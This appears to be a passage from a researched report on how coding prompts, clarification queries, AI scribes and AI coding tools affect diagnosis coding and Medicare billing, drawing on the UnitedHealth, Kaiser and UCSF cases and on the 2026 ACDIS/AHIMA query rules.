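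The Senate staff did not judge whether individual diagnoses were appropriate, according to The Independent's *UnitedHealth accused of using ‘aggressive’ tactics to boost government payments*. Their report does not accuse UnitedHealth of misconduct, according to Becker's *Senate finds UnitedHealth used ‘aggressive strategies’ in Medicare Advantage*. The staff concede that physicians interpret definitions differently, so coding can vary without upcoding, as Murphy notes in *Grassley Report of UnitedHealth Group takes aim at these 20 diagnoses*. UnitedHealth said it disagreed with the report and that its programs comply with Medicare's requirements.

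UnitedHealth also sells its criteria, coding tools and staff to rival insurers, according to Healthcare Uncovered's *Senate Judiciary*. Some of those rivals may therefore use similar prompts. If they do, comparing UnitedHealth with the rest of the industry understates the prompts' effect.

### The review of 200 home visits

After Stephen Hemsley returned as chief executive in 2025, UnitedHealth promised outside reviews of its practices. In July 2026 it published a review of HouseCalls by FTI Consulting, a firm it had hired. FTI randomly sampled 200 home visits from 2025, which had produced 494 HCCs, about two and a half per visit. Medical records supported 477 of them, or 96.6 percent.

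The company then searched the wider records of the 17 members whose diagnoses had failed. According to Healthcare Dive, FTI accepted paid claims as support for 12 of them, leaving five. UnitedHealth did not answer the publication's questions about how much Medicare had paid for the 17, or what a 3.4 percent error rate would cost across the whole business.

Becker's *UnitedHealth* lists several government figures that UnitedHealth compared with its 3.4 percent. The 9.4 percent of HCCs that CMS found to be in error is a closer match than the 4.94 percent payment error rate that CMS found for the whole program in 2023, which is a share of dollars. With a sample of 494, the true HouseCalls rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 5 percent, still well below 9.4 percent. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that in 2025 HouseCalls rarely submitted a diagnosis that its nurses had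 not documented.

Kelly explains in *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question* that FTI compared the submitted codes with the records of the same home visits. A match does not make the prompts neutral, because a nurse who accepts a suggested diagnosis also writes the record that supports it. FTI did not check whether the patients had the diseases, and a company spokesperson told Kelly that government audits don't either. If a nurse properly documented secondary hyperaldosteronism based on the software's rule, the diagnosis could pass without a blood test. Wright and colleagues' 2012 accuracy check had a milder form of the same weakness.

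CMS officials had noticed this problem years earlier. A 2015 presentation obtained by KFF Health News described one purpose of home assessments as creating medical records to support diagnoses. A former CMS official testified that colleagues had heard of people using home visits to "RADV-proof" their diagnoses. RADV is the agency's name for its audits of Medicare Advantage diagnoses.

Prompts can also be one-sided when every recorded diagnosis is accurate. If the software reminds nurses only of conditions that raise payment and they miss others, reviewers will find no error, because they start from the diagnoses the company submitted for payment. To test whether the prompts are neutral, an auditor would also have to count missed diagnoses, including those that don't affect payment, and measure how often the software prompts nurses to remove a diagnosis.

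David Meyers, a health services researcher at Brown University, told Kelly that home assessments may record diagnoses that don't affect the patient's care. Paul Jacobs, a health economist at Johns Hopkins, found that home assessments and chart reviews raised Medicare Advantage risk scores by 7.4 percent in 2021. He objects to the payments even if the coding is accurate, because he thinks many of the codes never lead to care.

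A low error rate among 2025 diagnoses is weak evidence about the accuracy of the diagnoses behind the Journal's figures, which cover 2018 to 2021. Payments for 2025 diagnoses follow the V28 model, which no longer covers many cases of peripheral artery disease.

In September 2026 the inspector general released audits of earlier payments to one Humana and one UnitedHealthcare plan, which found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). UnitedHealthcare's part was at least $46.9 million for 2020 and 2021 (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*). These totals can't show which diagnoses began as a prompt. The Justice Department is also conducting civil and criminal investigations of UnitedHealthcare's Medicare billing, but they had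 led to no enforcement action by July 2026.

### Diagnoses that appear nowhere else

Unlike FTI, the HHS inspector general checked in its 2024 report whether anyone had acted on a diagnosis, rather than whether the record supported it. It searched the 2022 records of Medicare Advantage members for diagnoses that appeared in a health risk assessment, or in a chart review linked to one, but in no other visit, test or procedure that year. It found 1.7 million members with such diagnoses and estimated that the diagnoses raised payments for 2023 by $7.5 billion.

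Home assessments made up 13 percent of the records and brought in 46 percent of the money. They brought in $1,869 each on average, compared with $365 for assessments in clinics or other facilities. Mathews and colleagues calculated a similar amount, $1,818 per home visit, for 2019 to 2021. One company, which covered 28 percent of members, received about two-thirds of the $4.7 billion from home assessments and linked chart reviews. Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group tops list of Medicare Advantage insurers receiving billions* identifies it as UnitedHealth, which called the findings misleading and incomplete.

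Most of the remaining $2.8 billion came from assessments in clinics and other facilities. These include annual wellness visits, where Vanderbilt's alert becomes required. If a doctor reconfirms an old diagnosis at such a visit because the alert lists it, and has no other reason to deal with it that year, the result would be this pattern. The diagnosis could be a stable illness that needs no attention or a mistake that nobody has removed.

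According to the inspector general, the diagnoses may have been wrong, in which case Medicare should not have paid for them, or right, in which case the patients went without care for serious diseases. Some records may also be missing, because the report did not check whether insurers had submitted all of them and could not include care from the Veterans Health Administration. It also did not compare the diagnoses with medical charts. A year of records with no follow-up is more suspicious for HIV or heart failure, which need continuing treatment, than for a mild illness, which may need no more care that year.

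The HHS inspector general recommended restricting payment for diagnoses that appear only in home assessments and auditing those diagnoses. CMS declined to restrict payment, partly because the inspector general had not determined whether medical records supported the diagnoses. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the audit recommendation. The inspector general still lists both recommendations as unimplemented.

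## Clarification queries from coding staff

HCC alerts appear before or during a visit, but coding staff usually send clarification queries after the physician has written her note, to ask about what she wrote. Hospitals depend on these queries because coders may not make diagnoses themselves.

### From the chart to the payment group

An 80-year-old man arrives at the hospital with pneumonia. His blood oxygen saturation is 88 percent and he is breathing 28 times a minute. Staff give him oxygen for three days, and each day the physician in charge writes "pneumonia, on oxygen". On the second day a documentation specialist reads the chart, perhaps because software has flagged it. She sees that nobody has named the condition that made the oxygen necessary, so she sends the physician a query through the electronic record. The physician selects "acute respiratory failure" from a few options and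 signs. After the man goes home, the coder adds the code for it, and the grouping software moves the stay from DRG 195 to DRG 193.

Under the *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), a physician's signed answer to a query is enough to support a code if the answer is in the permanent record, even if the physician doesn't write the diagnosis anywhere else. The guidelines are the professional standard for these queries and come from ACDIS, the association of documentation specialists, and AHIMA, which represents people who manage health records, including coders.

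*Implementation of a Real-Time Documentation Assistance Tool*, a 2024 study from University of Chicago Medicine, describes how its 660-bed hospital handled queries. A query went first to the main author of the note, often a resident. If the resident declined, took too long or gave an answer that the sender considered unfavorable, the query went on to the attending physician, who supervises the resident. Asking the attending is reasonable because she is responsible for the diagnosis. But if only unfavorable answers get a second opinion, the hospital will miss the resident's mistakes in favorable ones.

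### Who picks the cases

Most charts have more gaps than anyone has time to ask about, so someone has to choose which ones to query. ACDIS and AHIMA do not expect a query for every discrepancy, and they give "lack of business need" as one reason not to send one. A hospital can therefore send queries mainly when the answer could bring in money.

Because of the payment tiers, one more diagnosis can raise the payment substantially for a stay without complications, but it usually adds nothing if the stay already has a major complication. The 80-year-old man may also be hard of hearing, which matters to whoever explains his medicines to him, but recording it would not change his DRG. A hospital that expects its specialists to earn back their salaries would direct them to ask about his breathing instead.

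Hospitals send queries to improve their quality ratings as well as their payments. These ratings compare a hospital's deaths and lengths of stay with what would be expected for patients as ill as its own, so a fuller list of diagnoses can improve them. Hospitals also send clinical validation queries, which may remove a diagnosis. For example, if a physician has written "acute respiratory failure" for a patient who was breathing 12 times a minute with nearly normal blood gases, a specialist can ask whether she stands by the diagnosis. The hospital may be paid less as a result, but it avoids a later dispute with an insurer.

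The balance between the two kinds of query would show a lot about a hospital's program, but published counts are hard to find. ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help* (2022), an article for hospital physicians, warns that unnecessary queries can lead to overdiagnosis, overcoding and overpayment. It advises physicians to ask for a summary of the types of queries they receive, which would at least show them the pattern.

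### What the rules require

The current rules on clarification queries date from August 2026, replace a 2022 version, and apply to both hospitals and doctors' offices. Hendren (2026) reports in *Note from the ACDIS Director* that close to 200 individuals and groups commented on the draft.

A query must cite raw evidence from the patient's record and give its location there. If the heart rate was 120, the specialist writes 120 and not "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat), because that word is already an interpretation. The query's title must not name a diagnosis that nobody has documented. The query must never mention payment, quality scores or the risk that an insurer will refuse the claim.

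Queries are usually multiple choice. Every option must fit the evidence, and the physician must be able to give a different answer, for instance under "other, please specify". "Unable to determine" is a common option, but ACDIS and AHIMA require it only in yes/no questions about whether a condition was present when the patient was admitted. In other queries, the hospital decides whether to offer it. A yes/no question may not introduce a new diagnosis. Queries may not use bold type, arrows or highlighting unless they come from the original record.

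These rules are not law. A query that meets the core requirements is still compliant despite an isolated slip, and the text includes a warning to insurers and auditors not to refuse a claim based on the rules alone. The professions that write the queries also wrote the rules, so this protection is unsurprising. The rules still matter in court, where the Justice Department has judged an insurer's queries against earlier versions.

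### Two queries about one patient

A specialist could ask about the 80-year-old man's oxygen like this:

> Subject: Respiratory status
>
> Emergency department vital signs, March 3: oxygen saturation 88% on room air, 28 breaths a minute. Admission note, March 3: "pneumonia, on oxygen, speaking in full sentences". Orders, March 3 to 5: oxygen at 2 liters a minute. Nursing record, March 4: saturation 95% on oxygen.
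>
> Please clarify the condition that the oxygen was treating.
>
> - Acute respiratory failure with hypoxia
> - Hypoxia without acute respiratory failure
> - Other (please specify)
> - Unable to determine

Or she could ask like this:

> Subject: Acute respiratory failure
>
> This patient was severely hypoxic and in respiratory distress on arrival. He meets the criteria for acute respiratory failure, which is a major complication and is missing from his DRG. Please add it to your discharge summary.
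>
> - Yes
> - No

The shorter message is a leading query. Its title gives the answer, it mentions payment, and it uses a yes/no question to introduce a new diagnosis. It also replaces the measurements with the specialist's own conclusions ("severely", "distress"). The most harmful change may be the least visible one, the removal of the line about speaking in full sentences. That line is the best evidence against respiratory failure, and a physician who remembers the patient poorly would have to open the chart to find it.

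The man may have had respiratory failure, and the physician might have chosen that diagnosis however the query was worded. But a "yes" to the leading query is weak evidence of what she thinks.

The neutral query also influences physicians, because it shows them a diagnosis they had not written and lets them record it with one click. The rules permit an even narrower choice. One model query from ACDIS and AHIMA describes a patient with severe lung disease on continuous home oxygen and offers two answers, chronic respiratory failure or another explanation that the physician must type. The diagnosis is very likely right in that example, but disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and extra effort discourages corrections, as it did in the data-labeling experiment.

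No trial seems to have sent neutral and leading versions of the same query to different physicians and checked the answers against the charts. Such a trial would be cheap to run with written cases. Without one, nobody knows how much of the queries' influence the rules on wording remove.

### AutoDx: the question inside the note

The Chicago study tested a way to make most queries unnecessary. Physicians at the hospital built a tool called AutoDx into their electronic record. It checked for certain test results, orders and measurements and inserted text into the note the physician was writing.

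AutoDx worked in three ways, depending on the diagnosis. For obesity, or malnutrition that a dietitian had recorded, it needed only one piece of data to add the diagnosis to the note automatically. For low potassium, magnesium or phosphate, it looked for a low result together with an order to replace the mineral. If the physician had not ordered a replacement, it prompted her for a reason. For conditions such as brain swelling and types of heart failure, the data were not enough to establish the diagnosis, so the tool placed a link in the note to a short list of possible diagnoses, and she had to choose one or decline. She could not sign the note until she had dealt with every such item.

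Only the last of these resembles a query. In the simpler cases the diagnosis was a default, because it stayed in the note unless the physician deleted it.

The first test compared queries to the hospital's general physicians before and after the tool was introduced in early 2020. Queries about the targeted diagnoses fell from 0.15 per patient in January to 0.07 in March, while queries about other common diagnoses stayed at 0.12. The physicians had only a brief introduction to the tool, so training probably doesn't explain the drop. However, the comparison covers only one month before and one month after, because the pandemic prevented a longer one.

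The larger test took place in the neurological intensive care unit, where the tool went into clinical use in June 2022.

| | April 2021–May 2022 | July 2022–April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 826 | 680 |
| Queries | 1,280 | 443 |
| Queries per admission | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| Share of queries about targeted diagnoses | 54.9% | 37.1% |
| Case-mix index | 4.00 | 4.55 |
| Days in hospital beyond the expected number | 3.98 | 3.34 |
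| Ratio of actual to expected deaths | 0.152 | 0.177 |

The drop in the share understates the change because total queries also fell. Targeted queries fell from about 0.85 to 0.24 per admission, or roughly 72 percent, while all other queries fell from about 0.70 to 0.41, or 41 percent. Around the time the tool arrived, the unit had also told its teams to document more carefully and answer queries promptly, and it ran training sessions several times a week for a month, with follow-up afterwards. If this campaign alone would have cut targeted queries by 41 percent too, they would have fallen to about 0.50, and the tool accounts for the rest of the drop.

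*Implementation of a Real-Time Documentation Assistance Tool* argues against a general training effect because queries about encephalopathy (impaired brain function) and about conditions present on admission did not change significantly. Queries about abnormal findings and uncertain diagnoses did fall significantly, and the study suggests that AutoDx's standard wording may have contributed to that drop. The tool's effect is therefore probably larger than the cautious estimate, but it is hard to say by how much.

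The evidence for the rise in the case-mix index is weaker. A rise of 0.55 would be worth about $4,000 per Medicare stay at the 2026 base rates, before adjustments, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.0, so the true rise could be small. Payment weights vary widely among patients in this unit, and a few more brain operations or long spells on a ventilator would raise the average regardless of what the notes contained.

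A before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out. It also cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of the training, the end of the pandemic's worst waves, or CMS's yearly revision of the DRG weights, and the study mentions no adjustment for any of these. Better documentation should raise the expected number of deaths and so lower the ratio of actual to expected deaths, but the ratio rose, though not significantly. The hospital planned to extend AutoDx to all its services. If it had chosen the order at random, the services still waiting would have formed a control group.

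The study did not check whether the patients had the diagnoses. The team reviewed small batches of records for accuracy but reported no figures. For anemia, which the team added later, doctors answered "already documented" or only "other" less than 9 percent of the time, and the team interpreted this as a success rate above 90 percent. That figure is an acceptance rate, and physicians had a reason to accept because they could not sign their notes without answering.

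Training alone can also change what doctors write. Reyes and colleagues, cited in the Chicago study, found that a documentation course in an academic surgery department improved the department's quality measures and raised hospital charges. Neither higher charges nor a higher case-mix index shows that the new diagnoses were right.

### Kaiser Permanente's queries

The most detailed record of queries under financial pressure comes from a lawsuit against affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which combines an insurer with medical groups that treat its members. About 2 million of those members are on Medicare. In January 2026 the affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage members, according to the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The False Claims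 Act is the federal law against knowingly billing the government falsely.

Kaiser did not admit wrongdoing. It said it had settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of litigation, and that the case involved a dispute over how to interpret Medicare's requirements, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. A federal court dismissed the lawsuits in March 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The allegations appear in the Justice Department's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022), which quotes many internal messages but presents only the government's side.

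According to the complaint, Kaiser's software searched members' records for key words, test results and drugs that suggested a diagnosis nobody had recorded. Another program looked for old diagnoses that no doctor had repeated that year. Both programs looked only for conditions that raised payment. When two auditors discussed searching for a condition linked to a deadly cancer, a manager replied that the strategy was to pursue only conditions in the payment models. The searches also left out Kaiser's patients in traditional Medicare, whose diagnoses brought no extra payment.

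Kaiser then asked physicians to add the diagnoses to notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Such a late addition, called an addendum, is legitimate if it corrects or completes the note. But a diagnosis from an office visit counts only if it required or affected care at that visit, so adding even a true diagnosis that played no part in the visit creates an invalid code.

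Several of the quoted queries openly break the rules. One told a physician that her patient had atherosclerosis (hardening) of the aorta, based on a chest x-ray, and asked her to add it. Another began "for reimbursement". In a third case, a physician had chosen "failure to thrive" for a patient who was losing weight, and Kaiser asked her to consider cachexia, severe wasting caused by an underlying illness. When she had not replied after a week, a regional physician director wrote that the diagnosis brought "significant additional resources". She added it two days later.

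In Northern California, a physician who added the queried diagnosis was generally finished, while one who refused had to justify the decision in writing, often through several levels of review. A manager defended the reviews, saying physicians would be less likely to add diagnoses if they knew nobody was checking refusals.

The complaint contains one of the few published agreement rates for queries. In Colorado in 2014, 10,900 queries led to 9,432 addenda (87 percent) and $17.4 million in payments. That rate was more than twice the acceptance rate in either of Wright and colleagues' problem-list trials. But Colorado's physicians had to respond, the organization had paid them stipends for doing so, and its director of coding told supervisors that a query should take no more than a minute, so the higher rate does not mean that Kaiser's queries were more accurate. One physician added a breathing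 disorder that occurs in obese people to the record of a woman who was 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighed 108 pounds.

Two comparisons in the complaint are harder to attribute to sicker patients. Northern California's physicians added aortic atherosclerosis by addendum 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012, after Kaiser began a campaign to record it. They also added cachexia more than 120 times as often as physicians in Southern California and Colorado, which had no cachexia campaign. Some of the extra diagnoses may have corrected earlier omissions, but illness does not vary that much between these regions.

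Whether the patients had the recorded conditions seems to depend on the diagnosis. One Kaiser physician called aortic atherosclerosis "nearly ubiquitous" in patients of the age in question and clinically inconsequential in almost all cases, so many of those diagnoses were probably correct but irrelevant. When physicians worried about the follow-up that the diagnosis would require, Kaiser stopped automatically enrolling these patients in its program to prevent heart attacks and strokes, but the diagnosis continued to bring in money.

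Kaiser's own auditors examined more than 27,000 addenda in 2015 and found errors in about 75 percent. The errors included addenda written more than a month late and conditions not addressed at the visit, so the figure measures invalid codes, not wrong diagnoses. For cachexia, reviewers found that the documentation was missing or contradicted the definition of the disease in over 90 percent of the cases that began with a query, which is much closer to a count of wrong diagnoses.

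### Queries that software triggers or writes

By 2011, Kaiser was using a language-processing program to choose cases by searching radiology reports for aortic atherosclerosis. A large language model can now read the whole chart and write the clarification query as well.

Under the 2026 ACDIS and AHIMA rules, a message is a query if it presents a physician with a specific diagnosis or documentation option to consider for a specific patient's visit or stay, whatever the software calls it. ACDIS and AHIMA give HCC prompts in the electronic record as an example. Reference material that does not steer the physician towards an answer for that patient is exempt. An AI-written query must cite or link to its evidence and allow for another answer, and it may not order the options to favor one. If the physician declines, staff may not send her the same question by hand just to get her to change her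 answer.

The rules allow a hospital to let an AI tool send queries without a person reading each one first, if the hospital regularly audits a sample. A tool that writes thousands of queries would save little work if someone had to approve each one. However, a badly worded template could reach many physicians before auditors notice.

The use of old records is harder to regulate. According to the Justice Department, AHIMA's 2008 rules gave an emergency room record from the previous week as an example of information that a query should not introduce. The 2026 version allows evidence from earlier visits if something in the current record prompted the search, and calls a search without such a trigger "mining". Any symptom, drug or finding is enough if a reasonable professional would see a possible link to an earlier diagnosis. A prescription for metformin could therefore justify searching the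 80-year-old man's old records for complications of diabetes. Such a search takes a specialist time, so she would do it only when it looked worthwhile, but software could do it for every patient.

It is also unclear how the ban on mining applies to alerts that list last year's HCCs. Nothing in this year's record prompts these alerts, and the rules prohibit queries based solely on earlier documentation. But the rules also accept that queries before an office visit often start from the problem list and earlier notes, so a clinic could argue that its alert complies.

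ACDIS and AHIMA acknowledge that an AI tool's design or training data may favor reimbursement over accuracy. They advise hospitals to check its queries for leading language, badly sourced evidence and poorly constructed options. These checks cover only the queries the tool has sent, so they would not catch a tool that words its queries neutrally but sends them only when the answer could raise the payment.

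## AI scribes and AI coding assistants

Unlike a clarification query, which comes after the note, an AI scribe drafts the note itself, so it can affect the code before the doctor types anything. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, cites an American Medical Association survey of clinicians. The share who used AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of scribes, describes faster adoption at one health system, where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months.

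### From the conversation to the claim

Suppose the 80-year-old man comes in about a cough and his doctor turns on a scribe. A microphone records the conversation, and software separates the voices and transcribes them. A large language model turns the transcript into a draft note. Many products then propose diagnoses and a visit level. The doctor edits and signs the draft, which then goes to the coder and the billing software like any other note.

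Some scribes are separate apps, and the doctor has to copy their text into the patient's record. Others work inside the record. In *Ambience’s compliance-first approach to documentation*, the scribe maker Ambience Healthcare advertises software that suggests diagnoses and visit levels during the visit, and that reads and writes the diagnoses in the record. Such a scribe combines the pick list, the prompt and the clarification query in one program.

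### Three points where the code can rise

An AI scribe can lead to a higher billing code without suggesting one. A doctor's own note might say "Cough, probably viral. Diabetes: increase metformin", and she might bill level 3 out of habit. The scribe's draft also records that she went over the patient's blood sugar and kidney results and discussed side effects, which makes level 4 easier to justify. If she did all of that, the higher level corrects undercoding.

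Bobby DuPre, chief medical information officer for the clinics of FMOL Health in Louisiana, believes this is common. He says burnt-out clinicians often write only what they need to submit a bill, usually for level 3, although many of their visits were complex or long enough for level 4 or 5 (Trang, 2026, *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs*, STAT).

A fuller note can also overstate a visit. If the man mentions that his knees ache and the doctor only nods, the draft may list knee pain beside the problems she dealt with. The extra problem could support a higher billing level, and an auditor reading the note can't tell that she did nothing about his knees.

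The tool can also propose the code itself. If the draft arrives with visit level 4 filled in, that level becomes the default, and the doctor has to choose to lower it.

Finally, the tool can remind the doctor of a condition that came up in the visit but is missing from her list of diagnoses. In DuPre's example, a urinary tract infection, the software offers to add the diagnosis and to write the assessment and plan from what the doctor said. MiADE, the London tool that suggests diagnoses from saved notes, uses what the doctor has typed, while a scribe's reminder can use anything said in the room.

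Such a reminder could be useful for the 80-year-old man. He mentions that his feet tingle, the tool suggests diabetic nerve damage, and his doctor records a diagnosis she has left out for years. But another patient's feet may tingle because metformin has lowered his vitamin B12. If the tool suggests only diabetic nerve damage, it presents his symptom as a diagnosis that no doctor has made.

DuPre also says that scribes raise billing by saving time, which many doctors use to see more patients. More visits bring in more money even if the codes don't change, so a study that measures only revenue cannot show how much the coding changed.

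### When one program writes the note and the code

Doctors have always written the notes that justify their own codes, based on what they saw and heard. With an AI scribe, the software writes the note and the doctor checks it, so one misunderstanding can produce a wrong note and a wrong code that agree with each other.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, explains that an AI scribe interprets a conversation as well as transcribing it, so it can leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or add something nobody said. Suppose a patient says his brother has lost the feeling in his feet, and the draft note records the symptom as the patient's. The tool then proposes a code for diabetic nerve damage and cites the note as evidence. A coder who checks the code against the note can't catch the error, because the two match. FTI's review of UnitedHealth's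 home visits had the same limitation.

*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research by Topaz and colleagues, who found that some AI notes contained details of a physical examination absent from the visit and others omitted symptoms important for safety. An invented examination does not raise the visit level directly, but it can support a diagnosis. For example, an auditor would look for a sentence about reduced sensation in the feet to confirm diabetic nerve damage.

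*Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of these, 32 percent said errors occurred often or always, and 14 percent described errors with significant or critical implications. Errors were most common when several people were talking, when the history was complicated, and when the conversation was not in English. An elderly patient with six chronic illnesses who brings his daughter meets the first two conditions, and such patients also have the most diagnoses to code.

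In the same survey, 55 percent of users rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. Hurried doctors also leave things out of the notes they write themselves. But the survey counted only errors that users had noticed, and Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that the mistakes can be hard to detect. The doctor checks the draft mainly against her memory of the visit, which is probably good if she reads the draft right away but much worse if she signs 20 notes in the evening.

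The recording would be a better check. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, and they want health systems to turn off any automatic acceptance of diagnoses and billing items. But the GAO notes that some tools do not store recordings or transcripts, which leaves an auditor with only the note. A person can also review the draft before it reaches the doctor. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts program in which a virtual scribe reviewed and finished each AI draft. This helps only if the reviewer can check the draft against the conversation.

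### Tools that code the finished note

AI coding assistants work from the finished record. Tools that suggest codes for a professional coder to review are already widely used, according to the GAO, and newer ones may assign codes without a person.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI coding models show the evidence for their codes. The model estimates how likely each possible code is to apply to the document. A separate calculation then scores how much each word contributed to the result, so that the software can highlight the most important words for the coder.

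To test the highlighting, Beckh and colleagues used 61 discharge summaries in which professional coders had marked 586 pieces of evidence. In about 80 percent of cases, the best model highlighted at least one of the words the coders had marked. Exact matches were much rarer. Two of the researchers compared the complete misses with the coders' evidence by hand and judged that about half meant the same thing. The models were more likely to be wrong about a code when they highlighted few words, which could help a hospital decide which suggestions to check first.

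Requiring only one shared word is a low standard, because a model that highlights "diabetic" and ignores "no evidence of" next to it would pass. Even good highlighting shows only where the model found its support. If a scribe has written a false sentence, a coding assistant can highlight that sentence and still be correct by every measure in the test.

The GAO cites one developer's report that its software coded with more than 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital health system, and that the emergency departments saved over $1 million a year in coding costs. The GAO also warns that few independent studies have evaluated the accuracy of scribes or coding tools. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose codes count as correct. In the records that Beckh and colleagues used, two teams of professional coders followed different rules, one for hospital billing and one for physicians'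 services. In the 118 notes that both teams coded, they agreed on 331 codes, while 1,602 codes appeared on only one team's list.

### What happened to billing at UCSF

The most detailed study of AI scribes and billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco, which offered scribes to 2,018 physicians starting in August 2023. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025 to 698 physicians who adopted a scribe and 867 who did not. It measures billed work in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare assigns to each service and multiplies by a dollar rate.

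The study compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits a week (0.05 to 1.56). UCSF gives these increases as 5.8 and 2.8 percent. At Medicare's 2025 rate, the additional RVUs were worth $3,044 a year per physician.

The paper does not divide the gain between more visits and higher codes, but its figures allow a rough estimate. A gain of 1.81 RVUs, or 5.8 percent, implies that a physician billed about 31 RVUs a week without a scribe. The same calculation for visits gives about 29 a week, or 1.1 RVUs per visit. At that rate, the 0.80 extra visits would account for about 0.9 of the 1.81 RVUs, roughly half, and more billed work per visit would account for the rest. This agrees fairly well with the study's separate finding that adopters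 billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (0.02 to 0.07), an increase of 3 or 4 percent. The confidence interval for visits is wide, so the true division could be quite different.

Billed work per visit can rise without a higher visit level, because RVUs also include procedures and other services. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for visit length, so longer visits probably don't explain the increase. They say further research must establish whether it reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

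The study could understate the effect of scribes. The researchers counted every visit after a physician adopted a scribe, including visits where the physician did not turn it on. They also adjusted for how ill each patient was, using a score based on the previous year's visits. If scribes led physicians to record more diagnoses, patients would gradually look sicker, and the adjustment would remove some of the change the study was meant to detect. The study could also overstate the effect, because the adopters were volunteers who may have signed up just as they were planning to see more patients. It is reassuring, though, that their billing had followed the same trend as that of non-adopters beforehand.

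The share of claims that insurers denied did not change. According to UCSF's summary, physicians gained revenue without compromising documentation quality. Shreya Shah and Patricia Garcia, Stanford physicians who wrote an editorial on the study, went further and told Medscape that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity" (*AI Scribes Boost Physician RVUs but Could Also Raise Healthcare Costs*, 2026, reposted by Awesome Capital).

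The denial rate can't support either statement. Insurers pay most claims without reading the note, and a level 4 claim looks the same whether or not the visit justified that level. The study did not compare notes or codes with what had happened in the visits. It also ended six months before the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level, which Dai and colleagues date to October 2025.

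### The five-center study and the randomized trials

A larger study in JAMA followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centers, 1,809 of whom chose to use a scribe. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* reports that users had 0.49 more visits a week and brought in $167.37 more a month. That works out to about two extra visits a month and about $79 in added revenue for each. Since $79 is a plausible price for an office visit, the extra visits could account for the whole gain with no change in codes.

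Scribe users in that study also spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time as those who used it less. If scribes raise the codes physicians record, the effect should be largest among these heavy users, and an average over all adopters would understate the effect on them.

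Clinicians chose whether to use a scribe in both studies. Randomized trials avoid this self-selection, but the trial results that reviewers have summarized mostly concern clinicians' working lives. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a trial in which two products, DAX and Nabla, both improved physicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire, and DAX also reduced their reported workload. These scores do not measure which codes physicians chose. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 27 sources, includes two randomized trials. Its themes include workload, accuracy, patients' experience, patient flow and fairness, but not coding.

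An older experiment measured billed work after the Veterans Health Administration randomly assigned human scribes to some of its cardiology and orthopedics clinics. Productivity fell in both specialties, but it fell less with scribes. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* reports adjusted differences per full-time clinician of 8.48 visits and 25.17 RVUs in cardiology, and 12.50 visits and 17.26 RVUs in orthopedics. That is about three more RVUs for each additional visit in cardiology and about 1.4 in orthopedics. Fuller records may explain some of the difference, but so may the mix of procedures. Some of what people attribute to AI may happen whenever someone other than the clinician takes the notes.

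### The Peterson institute and the $1,004

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, has said most clearly that scribes raise costs. In a 2025 report it had still called their financial effect unclear. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting it held with leaders of health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Trang that the investors, insurers and health systems had all agreed in private that scribes were clearly increasing coding intensity. These people have seen their own organizations' data, and the health systems had little reason to admit it. But their agreement doesn't show how large the effect is or whether the new codes are more accurate.

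In October 2026 the institute published a broader report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. According to Pennic (2026) in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, the report argues that AI could help the health system reach undertreated patients, but that administrative AI is driving upcoding because most American payment still rewards the volume and intensity of services. Pennic reports that an AI scribe increases level 5 visits by 5 percent, level 4 visits by returning patients by 7 percent, and billing by $1,004 a month per doctor.

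These figures seem to come from one customer of the scribe company Suki. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, attributes the $1,004 to one health system. In January, HIT Consultant (2026) had reported the same amount for McLeod Health, where level 3 visits by returning patients fell by 18.2 percent, level 4 visits rose by 7.3 percent and level 5 visits by 5.0 percent.

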